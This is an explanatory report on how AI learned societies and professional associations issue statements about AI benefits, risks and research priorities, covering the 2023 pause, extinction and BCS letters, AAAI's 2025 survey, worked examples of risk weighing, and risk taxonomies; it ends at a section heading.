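# What AI professional bodies say about the benefits, risks and research priorities of AI

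## Who speaks for the AI profession, and what a statement commits them to

Learned societies and professional associations in computing publish letters, panel reports, policy briefs and codes about artificial intelligence (AI). These statements cover AI's benefits and possible harms, which research deserves funding, and what companies and practitioners owe the public. Both kinds of organisation are membership bodies, but a learned society exists to advance a field of study, while a professional association sets standards of competence and conduct for an occupation. Several of the larger computing organisations are both.

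None of these organisations speaks for everyone who works on AI. Building an AI system requires no licence or membership, so a researcher at a large AI company may belong to all of them or to none. The weight of a statement therefore depends on who drafted it, who approved it, and who has to do anything differently because of it.

### The organisations

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the professional body most closely tied to AI research. Founded in 1979, it describes itself as a nonprofit scientific society for the study of thought and intelligent behaviour and "their embodiment in machines". It runs conferences, publishes research and advises funders. Under its bylaws, anyone whose application it accepts becomes a member on paying dues. Regular members elect the president-elect and twelve councillors, but student members cannot vote.

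The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers computing as a whole. It was founded in 1947, according to the *About Us* page of its San Francisco Bay Area Chapter. ACM has more than 100,000 members, over half of them outside the United States. Its purposes include education, research and professional standards. Its highest authority is a 16-member Council, according to ACM's *About Governance*.

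IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is larger and broader still. It traces its origin to the 1963 merger of two engineering institutes, founded in 1884 and 1912. IEEE reports more than 486,000 members in that account and over 533,000 on another page, where it states its purpose as advancing technology for the benefit of humanity. IEEE says that only individuals can join, which distinguishes it from a trade association of companies.

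The British Computer Society (BCS) dates from 1957 and, according to its *About us* page, has over 70,000 members in 150 countries. Under its royal charter, a formal grant from the British Crown, BCS is responsible for setting standards of competence, conduct and ethical practice for the IT profession. It therefore fits the definition of a professional association more closely than AAAI does.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are honorary societies whose members elect new members. Congress chartered the oldest, the National Academy of Sciences, in 1863 to advise the government, and expert committees still write reports under the Academies' name for federal agencies.

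The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the newest of these bodies. According to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates, a steering committee under Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, first met in 2024, and the association incorporated as a nonprofit that November. Its first conference, in February 2025, drew 700 attendees, according to AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research. IASEAI fits a little awkwardly among professional bodies because its focus is a cause more than an occupation. It aims to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Some of its money comes from a campaigning organization, the Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) lists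 a $1.95 million grant for general support.

### The forms a statement takes

An officers' letter is a public letter that a body's present or past leaders sign in their own names, without a vote of the body. A presidential panel is a group of experts whom a society's president appoints to study and report on a question. A position statement is a text that a body, or a committee it has authorized, has formally adopted. Technical briefs explain a technology to outsiders in a few pages. Codes of ethics set out how members should behave, and member surveys collect individual answers to a questionnaire.

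| Form | Who drafts it | Who approves it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' letter | The signatories | Each signatory, individually | Nobody |
| Presidential panel report | Experts the president chooses | The panel | Nobody |
| Position statement | Usually a policy committee | A board, or a committee with delegated authority | People who speak for the body |
| Technical brief | Named specialists | The council or committee that publishes it | Nobody |
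| Code of ethics | A committee of the body | The governing council or board | Every member |
| Member survey | Staff or organisers write the questions | Nobody approves the answers | Nobody |

If a form of statement binds anyone, it binds people within the body that issued it. IEEE requires all its public policy communication, including testimony and social media posts, to be consistent with an approved position statement or white paper. ACM's code of ethics sets out "every member's commitment to ethical professional conduct", and IEEE members also agree to follow a code when they join. No form of statement in the table obliges a company to publish a safety test or a government to fund a laboratory unless a legislature or regulator takes up the recommendation.

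### Harder cases

The AAAI presidents' letter of 2023, which discusses both the benefits and the risks of AI and calls for wide collaboration, appears to give the views of its signatories rather than those of the society, although AAAI published it. The nineteen signatories were eighteen current or former AAAI presidents and one president-elect. They wrote "as researchers who have served in leadership positions", and a closing line attributes the views to them and "not necessarily" to "their institutions". The institutions listed beside the names are employers such as IBM and Cornell University, so the line clearly covers employers, but it may not cover AAAI. The body of the letter is better evidence that the signatories were not writing for the society, because they urge "the AAAI and its members" to do more on safety and ethics, and a society does not normally address recommendations to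 itself.

AAAI could instead have adopted a statement through its Executive Council, which holds all corporate powers, or through a vote of its members. A petition from 5% of members can force a special meeting, and a majority vote with a quorum present counts as an act of the membership. The letter mentions neither procedure. Members had elected most of its signatories, which gives them some standing, but they were elected to run a society. Members break no rule by disagreeing with the letter, whether they think it overstates or understates the risks.

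The 2025 report has stronger institutional backing but is still not AAAI's position. The bylaws let a president, with the consent of the other senior officers, set up committees to study issues. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then president, selected 24 researchers, and AAAI's executive director and office staff supported the work. Counting Rossi, the panel had 25 members, and another 15 people contributed, according to Naylor. A disclaimer at the front describes the findings as "opinions of the panel members". That slightly overstates how far the members share each opinion, because each of the 17 chapters had its own chair or chairs. All the members could comment on any chapter, but a sentence about exaggerated claims for AI mainly represents the view of Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired the chapter on that subject, and less directly the views of the other 24.

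The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US group that gathers researchers' ideas about where computing should go next, ran a parallel exercise with roundtables at AAAI's 2025 conference. The disclaimer in CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) is narrower. It says the ideas are "those of the authors", and the researchers who attended the roundtables are not responsible for them.

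ACM's US Technology Policy Committee, which writes to federal agencies and legislators, can speak without any vote of the membership. Under ACM's *Operating Procedures of the U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (2021), it could take official positions that reflected its own views "but not necessarily those of ACM". There were three ways to pass one:

- a majority of those present at a meeting of the Secretariat, the committee's leadership group;
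- a majority of the whole Secretariat, voting online or by phone;
- two thirds of a smaller Executive Secretariat, which had to handle anything due within 72 hours.

The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (Medsker, 2024) lists seven people in that smaller group. Five votes were therefore enough to adopt an official position, in a committee of about 200 members and a society of more than 100,000.

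The rules have since changed. Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), subcommittees draft statements, the full committee comments on them, and ACM management and an Executive Committee give final approval. The Executive Committee has five members, plus six ACM office-holders who sit ex officio. The procedures no longer include voting thresholds or the sentence that separated the committee's views from ACM's. Management approval makes it harder for ACM to disown a statement afterwards, but ACM's members still have no vote on it, so it can't be taken as their opinion.

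An ACM "brief" may or may not advocate a policy. Medsker describes ACM's TechBriefs, a series of short technical bulletins with named authors, as meant to inform rather than to advocate. But in a "policy brief" from ACM's Europe committee in October 2025, seven named authors called for additions and amendments to the European Union's AI Act. The press release was headlined *ACM's Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025).

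IEEE has the most explicit approval process. According to IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026), the Board of Directors approves position statements on behalf of the global membership. Smaller units may issue their own statements if these do not contradict IEEE's global policies. The IEEE Computer Society's *Policies & Procedures Manual and Operations Handbooks* (2024) prescribes the wording of the disclaimer that a sub-unit must attach to an unapproved draft. At IEEE-USA, the unit for American members, a volunteer committee's draft goes through a government relations council and a communications review before it reaches IEEE-USA's own board. IEEE-USA asks readers not to attribute the final statement to IEEE as a whole.

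IEEE-USA describes the statements of its AI Policy Committee as "a consensus viewpoint of IEEE's U.S. membership". But in one of those statements, on the moderation of internet content, IEEE-USA claims only to offer "the considered judgment of a group" of members with expertise in the subject. The review procedure supports only this narrower claim, because committees and boards reviewed the text but the membership did not.

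Another difficulty is that the same people were involved in several of these documents. Eight of the nineteen signatories of the 2023 letter also sat on the 2025 panel. Rossi signed the letter, chaired the panel and, with David Leslie, wrote ACM's TechBrief on generative AI. Russell co-chaired the chapter of the AAAI report that welcomes the creation of IASEAI, whose steering committee he had led. This is not improper, since a field has a limited number of senior people willing to do unpaid committee work. But when two of these documents agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected people had written them.

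### The survey behind the 2025 report

Rossi wanted the report to include the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", so AAAI's staff prepared a survey on the report's topics. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%, leaving about 8%, or some 38 people, from the rest of the world.

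According to the report's introduction, more and more AI researchers work in companies because the necessary hardware is there. Only about 90 of the respondents came from corporate research, so on questions that depend on first-hand knowledge of the largest systems, the survey gives more weight to people who see them from outside. Roughly 95 respondents were students, who could not have voted in AAAI, so the survey was not equivalent to a ballot. The introduction also does not give the number of people invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate from it.

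Self-selection is the bigger problem. It occurs when people's views are connected to whether they choose to answer, and it happened twice here, because people chose whether to take the survey and then which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). The chapter on ethics and safety doesn't give this share, but probably about 160 people, a third of the sample, answered, since most of its percentages match whole numbers of people out of 160 (58.75% is 94 people, and 49.38% is 79). The figures for AI agents fit a group of 167 in the same way.

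In AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter that Brooks chaired, 79% of respondents rejected the statement that the current perception of AI capabilities matches reality (47% disagreed and 32% strongly disagreed), but only 36% of the sample answered questions on this theme.

- 36% of 475 is 171 people.
- 79% of 171 is about 135 people.
- 135 out of 475 is about 28% of everyone who took the survey.

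The other 304 respondents gave no answer. The true share of doubters in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if all 304 thought perception matched reality, to 92%, if they all doubted it. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who skipped the theme. The usual margin of error for 171 answers, about 6 percentage points either way, doesn't apply because the sample wasn't random. Someone irritated by hype has more reason to answer questions about it. Brooks's chapter includes a caution to readers about this bias.

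The statement's wording is also ambiguous, because a person could reject it for thinking that the public either overrates or underrates AI. The chapter interprets the answers to mean that perception is "overblown". A later question partly supports this reading, since 74% of those who answered agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research, but the 79% alone does not establish it. The printed figures also need checking, because the chapter reports 59% support for a public repository of AI predictions but divides it into 40% and 29%, which add up to 69%.

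Details like these tend to get lost in retelling. Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, distinguished the panel from the survey, describing 24 panel researchers and feedback from 475 others. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed a finding about human-like AI to "a panel of hundreds of artificial intelligence researchers", but the panel had 25 members, and the several hundred were people who had filled in parts of a questionnaire.

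### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and the choice of definition can decide an argument. The AAAI chapter on embodied AI, chaired by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, treats a physical body as essential to real intelligence in agents that act in the world. Someone who holds that view could deny that a program was generally intelligent even if it outperformed every living mathematician.

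Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want. The AAAI report uses the word in two senses. In the evaluation chapter, it is a matter of usability, meaning that users can control a system and modify its behaviour to suit their needs. In the ethics and safety chapter, it is the problem of "ensuring that AI systems help to bring about futures that humans prefer", which raises the question of which humans count, and whether they include people not yet born. A customer service program could easily be aligned in the first sense without anyone having made progress on the second.

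An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps toward a goal, for instance by comparing flights, choosing one and paying for it. Researchers have studied agents since the late 1980s, and the AAAI report describes them as wholly or partly autonomous systems that work on behalf of their users. The ACM Europe brief defines "agentic AI" more narrowly, as systems that set or refine plans and carry out tasks "with minimal or no human oversight". A booking program that asks permission before every payment is an agent under AAAI's definition but may not count as agentic AI under ACM's. Because ACM's definition includes limited oversight, a finding that "agentic AI" escapes supervision is partly true by definition.

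## What it means to weigh benefits against risks

These documents use "balance" as loosely as they use "AGI" and "alignment". In 2023, AAAI presidents promised "a balanced perspective" on progress in their field. Someone who asks for balance may only want the benefits and harms to be discussed together, which a government could do without changing any decision. Or they may want nobody to build a system until its makers have shown that it is safe, which could stop a laboratory's work for years.

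### Four public letters

The debate the presidents joined had started outside the professional bodies. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Near the end, after a long passage on risks, the letter accepted that AI could bring "a flourishing future". It said laboratories should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and it wanted more confidence for systems with larger potential effects.

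The AAAI letter followed in April 2023, according to The Peak's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ has some regrets*, published in May. Also in April, CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a news digest from a research centre at Georgetown University, described the debate as framed by two letters, the call for a pause and a response from the DAIR Institute, another research group. The AAAI signatories mention neither letter. Their terms as AAAI president run from 1980 to the mid-2020s. Fourteen of the nineteen list a university beside their names, three list a company (IBM, Microsoft and the AI research arm of the bank JPMorgan Chase), and two list no employer.

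The text that AAAI published begins with benefits, in roughly chronological order. The signatories first name uses that people may not notice, such as navigation, thousands of daily cancer screenings and the sorting of billions of letters. They then list achievements from roughly the previous two years. These are the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins, better hospital care, detailed weather prediction, new materials and ideas for engineers. The passage ends with a forecast that AI will be "increasingly game-changing" in healthcare, climate, education and engineering. After these benefits, the signatories discuss errors, bias, privacy, bad actors and jobs, and then describe remedies. The rest of the text contains requests to governments, companies and AAAI's own members.

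The letter offers balance, but it spends a paragraph of about 120 words on benefits and only one sentence, of 46 words, on risks. The next four sentences describe people and technologies already working on solutions, so every harm is paired with a remedy. The signatories add no similar caution to the benefits, although a promising medical tool can also fail. They give large numbers for the benefits and none for the risks, and those numbers count uses of AI rather than gains from it. The figure of thousands of screenings a day, for example, shows how often hospitals run the software but not how many tumours it found that a radiologist would have missed.

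Press coverage could give a different impression. The Peak grouped the signatories with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had begun to warn about AI, as people "sounding the alarm". People who read only that article would probably not realize that the letter opens with AI's use in the postal service.

One signatory of the AAAI letter, Bart Selman of Cornell University, also signed the pause letter, according to the Future of Life Institute. The AAAI letter neither supports nor opposes a pause, so people on either side of that question could sign it without contradicting themselves.

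The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a short statement on 30 May. Its signatories, who included Hinton and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement contains little else, and its brevity was deliberate. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble more than twice as long explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might help. The signatories did not mention benefits. They also did not ask anyone to stop work, so the heads of AI companies could sign and continue building AI.

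Eight days later, on 7 June, BCS began collecting signatures for an opposing letter. Fortune (2023) reported that BCS published the letter on 18 July with more than 1,370 names. BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* addressed the letter to the UK government and industry. In three sentences, the signatories denied that AI is an existential threat (one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), called AI "a transformative force for good" if people make the right decisions about it, and urged the UK to lead on professional standards. Many signatories worked outside computing, in fields such as health.

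The BCS letter makes good results from AI conditional on good decisions, but its denial of an existential threat is unconditional. It gives no argument for this. The signatures show only that more than a thousand people agree with the letter, just as the signatures on the extinction statement show only that people agree with that statement.

BCS's technical advisory group argued against a pause, saying that some countries and organisations would not obey it and that bad actors would gain an advantage. Someone who thought the danger very great could accept these practical objections and look for another way to slow AI development.

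### Four meanings of balance

In the weakest sense, weighing benefits against risks means listing what could go well and what could go badly. A more demanding method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A third approach is to set a risk limit, which caps the probability of a particular outcome, such as a catastrophe, however large the benefits. A fourth is to stop work until the developer provides good evidence of safety, so that missing evidence counts against going ahead.

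The numbers below are invented. They stand for points of public welfare, and each project has only two possible outcomes.

| Invented project | Good outcome | Catastrophe | Expected value | Within a 0.1% limit on catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 99% chance of gaining 100 | 1% chance of losing 5,000 | +49 | No |
| Modest | 99.95% chance of gaining 10 | 0.05% chance of losing 5,000 | +7.5 | Yes |
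| Trivial | 99.95% chance of gaining 2 | 0.05% chance of losing 5,000 | −0.5 | Yes |

The Bold project has an expected value of 49, which is 99% of 100 minus 1% of 5,000. A person who maximises expected value would choose it over the Modest project, but a regulator with a 0.1% risk limit would reject it because its 1% risk is ten times the limit. The regulator would still reject it if the gain were 1,000.

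The Trivial project falls well within the limit but does more harm than good on average, so the limit is not just a stricter version of expected value. A regulator who applied only the limit would approve it. In practice, a limit needs a second test of whether the project is worth doing at all.

Listing benefits and risks is not enough to tell the three projects apart, because each list would contain just a possible gain and a possible disaster.

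Whether to hold back a project depends on the evidence about its risk as well as on the risk itself. Suppose the Modest project's developers could run independent trials, each with the same chance of catastrophe as real use. After 300 trials without a failure, they could say with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 1%. To show that it was below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. The project would have been within the limit all along, but for most of that time nobody could have shown it. Real developers can't run thousands of trials that might each cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on smaller failures, tests of components and arguments about how the system works. People disagree about whether that evidence is good enough.

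Expected value can also favour waiting. Suppose that a year's delay reduces the Bold project's gain from 100 to 90, and that research during the year cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. The expected value rises from 49 to about 85. If the research achieves nothing, the expected value falls to about 39. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below roughly 0.8%, a cut of about a fifth. But if less careful developers overtake the others during the delay, as BCS feared, and the risk rises to 1.5%, the expected value drops to about 14. Much of the argument over the pause was about which of these things would happen in six months, and none of the four letters contains an estimate.

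### Where the bodies stand

The 2023 AAAI letter lists benefits and risks of AI but doesn't compare them. Its signatories clearly believe that AI will do more good than harm, but nothing in the letter would help a reader decide between the Bold project and the Modest one.

BCS went beyond a list and gave a verdict. Its signatories in effect removed the table's catastrophe column, at least for losses on the scale of human extinction. Without it, almost every useful project has a positive expected value, and the remaining task is to manage ordinary harms through standards and regulation. That conclusion follows if the risk is negligible, but a 2% chance of losing 5,000 is enough to give the Bold project a slightly negative expected value. The argument therefore depends mostly on the denial in the letter's first clause.

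The extinction statement does not fit any of the four meanings, because its signatories were comparing the danger of AI with other dangers. They wanted AI to rank with pandemics and nuclear war as a public priority, and someone could agree with that and still think that AI's benefits outweigh its dangers.

AAAI's 2025 report contains a stronger position than the presidents' letter. In the chapter on ethics and safety, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell call it "morally wrong to build AI that has a significant chance of wiping out humanity". They don't say how large a chance counts as significant. It could be one in ten or one in a million, so a company could accept the principle and still dispute whether it applied to its own work. Conitzer and Russell were writing as chairs of one chapter, so this is not AAAI's own position.

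Governments have not settled on a figure either. According to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), thresholds could determine when a system needs further risk assessment or mitigation, but it is still unclear which would be appropriate. Such a threshold is milder than the 0.1% limit in the table, because a developer who crosses it has to take more precautions but does not necessarily have to stop.

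IASEAI aims for systems that are "guaranteed" to operate safely and ethically. Taken literally, this standard is stricter than any numerical risk limit above zero. It would require developers to hold back only if they had to wait for the guarantee, and the mission statement does not specify whether they must.

The codes of conduct fall in between. Under ACM's code of ethics, members should not deploy a system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict unless they reassess it frequently. Under IEEE's code, members should put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, but the code does not set an acceptable level of risk.

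The clearest supporters of holding back, such as the Future of Life Institute, are not professional bodies. In September 2023 the institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) built on the pause letter by proposing that independent auditors test potentially dangerous systems before release, that governments prohibit the deployment of any system that failed, and that companies be required to hold a licence for large training runs. The institute complained that the race had "only accelerated" since March and that no company had developed the shared safety protocols it wanted. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, went further and called for a ban on development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

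### The 77% result

In the survey behind AAAI's 2025 report, 77% of respondents put the design of systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", and 23% chose the alternative, according to the report's summary. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes this summary, but the survey question itself may have been worded differently.

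The two figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose exactly one option, even though the options don't exclude each other. A researcher could want to pursue AGI directly and also insist on an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. The word "acceptable" makes the first option hard to refuse, since hardly anyone sets out to design a system with an unacceptable balance, so it is a little surprising that nearly a quarter of respondents did not choose it.

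Some of the 77% may have made their choice for reasons other than danger. Most respondents doubted that larger versions of current systems would produce AGI, and people who think a goal is out of reach have good reason to prefer another. Others may have disliked the goal itself. Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel, said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that if AGI implies replacing people, "AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it". Someone who agrees with her could choose the first option even if AGI were safe.

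The result also doesn't show which kind of balance respondents wanted. "An acceptable risk-benefit profile" could mean a positive expected value, a risk below some limit, or both, so two people who gave the same answer could still disagree about the Bold project.

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. Since 77% favoured an acceptable risk-benefit profile, at least 47% must have held both views if the same people answered both questions, wanting caution but not a pause.

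Their reasons for opposing a pause are less certain. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either don't support a halt or believe that nobody could enforce one. Respondents in the second group might welcome a halt if governments could enforce it. The 70% is therefore good evidence that these researchers would not have backed the pause letter's demand, but weaker evidence that they thought the danger was small.

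The Decoder also reports that 82% wanted AGI developed by private companies to be under public control. Many respondents must therefore have wanted both continued research and public control. The report's summary, which Gizmodo quotes, calls the responses "cautious yet forward-moving". That description fits the figures, but it is vague enough to fit almost any policy between a ban and no restrictions at all.

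O'Donovan and colleagues asked a larger group how AI's benefits compare with its risks. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI-related papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 87% said that the benefits outweigh the risks or that the two are balanced, and 9% said that the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the UK public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The comparison is rough because the researchers were surveyed globally and under 8% of those who received an invitation responded.

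The 87% reflects researchers' judgements about the total balance of benefits and risks, and is weak evidence of how they view catastrophe. A researcher who put the chance of disaster at 1% could see the Bold project's expected value of 49 and answer that the benefits outweigh the risks, while consistently supporting a 0.1% limit that would forbid the project. It would be a mistake to treat the 87% as evidence that AI researchers oppose strict limits, or the 77% as evidence that they support them.

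### Weighing by field and over time

An overall judgment of AI has to weigh benefits such as weather forecasting against risks such as cyberattacks. The National Academies have mostly avoided such a judgment by studying one field at a time. Kearney's *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* lists recent work on the future of employment, biotechnology and cybersecurity, along with an earlier meeting of experts on the responsible use of AI in research.

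The biotechnology study, a 2025 consensus report called *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, covers benefits and biosecurity together. The Academies said when announcing it that AI tools can enhance US biosecurity, but that monitoring and mitigation will be needed to protect against misuse. Conitzer and Russell's chapter has an example of how close benefit and risk can be: researchers showed that they could generate highly toxic molecules by reversing the sign in a system intended to do the opposite. That system's benefits can't be separated from its risks, so the practical choice is about who has access and what checks apply to its users.

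Weighing benefits against risks also means considering when each is expected, as in cybersecurity. In 2026 the Academies published a rapid expert consultation, which is shorter and faster than a full consensus study, on what recent advances in AI mean for the field. They announced that AI will raise cybersecurity risks in the near term, but they made the long-term benefit conditional, saying that AI can strengthen security with investment and coordination.

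Another invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose AI-assisted attacks do a country 30 points of harm a year for two years, and better defences then bring it 20 points of benefit a year for five years. The country gains 40 points overall, but if it doesn't invest in those defences, it loses 60. Even if it does invest, a hospital that attackers shut down in the first year gets nothing from better defences in the fourth. The total also doesn't show that the country would do better to invest before the first year starts.

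Weighing by field also keeps the benefits in one field from excusing unrelated risks in another. A government can, for example, restrict a tool for designing toxins without giving up AI weather forecasts. The AAAI presidents' list mixes fields together, so a reader could conclude that cancer screening is a reason to tolerate new tools for criminals.

Assessing benefits and risks separately for each field works less well for general-purpose models. One company may sell the same model to a hospital, a software firm and a biology laboratory, and its decision to train a more capable version affects all of them. After training, safeguards can block some uses while allowing others, but whoever decides whether to train the model has to combine the results from every field. None of the Academies' headline findings includes a method for doing so.

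### Is a list a weighing?

Someone who has to make a decision may complain that a list of benefits and risks doesn't help. The AAAI letter could have listed twice as many benefits without changing the case for or against a pause, because nothing in it connects the number of benefits to a choice. A list can even mislead, since five benefits beside five risks look evenly matched even if one risk is larger than everything else combined. Agreement on a list is also not much of an achievement, because it commits the signatories to so little.

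The usual defence is that a learned society has no agreed probabilities. Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve fails from records of many valves, but there are no comparable records of civilisations that built advanced AI. If AAAI had printed a figure for the chance of catastrophe, it would have suggested a precision that its members did not have, and many of them would have rejected it.

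O'Donovan and colleagues offer some support for this defence. They criticise an earlier survey that asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. They argue that such questions treat researchers as having privileged access to the future and conceal the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% were classed as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, and only about 21% were simply positive. An honest letter from such a group might well be a list of benefits and risks.

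Weighing benefits against risks is also difficult because it depends on values. Even if people agreed on the probability of a disaster, they would have to decide how many cancer screenings are worth a small increase in that probability, and computer scientists have no special authority on that.

The defence works well against the demand for an expected value, which requires a probability and a size for every outcome. It is weaker against the other ways of weighing. A body can publish a break-even point without endorsing any estimate. In the Bold project, for instance, expected value alone favours rejection only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 2%. People who disagree about the project can then focus on whether the chance is above that figure, although the calculation doesn't settle who is right. A risk limit requires some estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but not agreement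 on the value of the benefits.

Of the three, holding back requires the least agreement on numbers, because its central question is what evidence would be good enough. Researchers who disagree about the size of a danger can still agree that a particular test is worthless or that an audit would be informative. The nineteen presidents had the expertise to describe which test results would have led them to support a pause and which would have led them to oppose one, without estimating any probabilities.

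## How the risks are sorted into kinds

The nineteen signatories of the 2023 AAAI letter named five concerns about AI: systems may make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, provide bad actors with new tools and affect jobs. The list mixes events inside a system (errors), people (bad actors) and parts of an economy (jobs), so a single incident can belong under several headings. For example, a hospital program that wrongly puts patients from one ethnic group at the back of a queue has made both an error and a biased recommendation. The overlap does no harm in a short letter, but an official who used the list to count incidents would count some of them twice.

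The list also omits some risks, though the presidents introduced it with "including" and so did not offer it as complete. It leaves out misinformation, which was the most common choice (75%) among the roughly 160 people who answered the ethics and safety questions in AAAI's later survey. It has nothing on AI's use of energy and water, or on the danger that people might lose control of advanced AI, which the pause letter had raised in March. The presidents encouraged research on "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI", but they didn't name any of the longer-term ones.

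Critics of the pause letter named different harms. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) listed the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. (*Stochastic Parrots* was their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.) Synthetic media partly fits the presidents' phrase about new tools for bad actors. The exploitation of workers fits none of the five concerns, unless it counts as an effect on jobs.

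People who want a tidier arrangement usually sort AI's risks by cause, by time, or by the research community that studies them.

### Sorting by cause

The best-known scheme for sorting risks by cause comes from experts outside the professional societies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm; malfunctions, in which systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The report is part of a series chaired by Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, which began when governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI.

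One chatbot can pose all three kinds of risk. A thief may use it to write fraudulent emails, which is misuse. It may invent a court case for an honest lawyer, which is a malfunction. The systemic risk is that young people may lose a way into the profession if thousands of firms use it in place of junior writers, even though every copy works properly and nobody means harm.

The presidents' five concerns fit this scheme fairly well, but the latest edition of the *International AI Safety Report* omits two of them, privacy and bias. The 2025 edition treated privacy as a systemic risk, alongside copyright, market concentration and environmental effects. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of that edition, it grouped bias with malfunctions.

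| Concern in the 2023 AAAI letter | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Biased recommendations | Malfunction | Outside the scope |
| Threats to privacy | Systemic risk | Outside the scope |
| New tools for bad actors | Misuse | Misuse |
| Effects on jobs | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |

Bengio and his co-writers narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say they want to complement assessments of broader concerns, such as the work of a United Nations scientific panel, and they warn that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Because of the narrower scope, someone who used the 2026 edition as a checklist would miss privacy, which the scheme included a year earlier.

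The report offers an outside comparison for the professional bodies, but its agreement with AAAI is not wholly independent. Its 24 senior advisers, who did not write it, include Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, as well as former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich and Clara Neppel of IEEE.

Sorting risks by cause works best when a system has failed or someone has done wrong, and less well when a product harms people while doing what its maker intended. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* makes the related point that a reliable system is not necessarily safe, because it can do the same harmful thing every time. The labour practices that Gebru and colleagues object to are even harder to place, because much of the harm happens before anyone uses the product. For example, workers develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the outputs of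 generative systems, although no user has misused anything and the system has not necessarily failed. Gebru and colleagues write that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", but a scheme that sorts risks under users, faults and society has no category for builders.

Autonomous weapons are similarly hard to classify. An army that fires one is deliberately using AI to cause harm, which fits the definition of misuse, but a government that considers the attack lawful would reject the label. The 2026 edition has no section on such weapons.

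The term "systemic risk" has at least three meanings in these documents. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread use. They note that the EU's AI Act applies it to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may therefore be a systemic risk in European law, but their own scheme classes that danger as misuse. If thousands of modest programs together reduced employment, that would be a systemic risk in their scheme, even if no single model were dangerous enough to fall under the EU rule.

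A third meaning appears in AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026), an article from the blog of ACM's special interest group on AI. Under "systemic risk and critical infrastructure", the article describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 that disrupted payment platforms and smart beds. The concern is that many services depend on a few suppliers. This is close to the "single points of failure" in the 2025 international report, but it applies even if AI did not cause the outage.

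### Sorting by time

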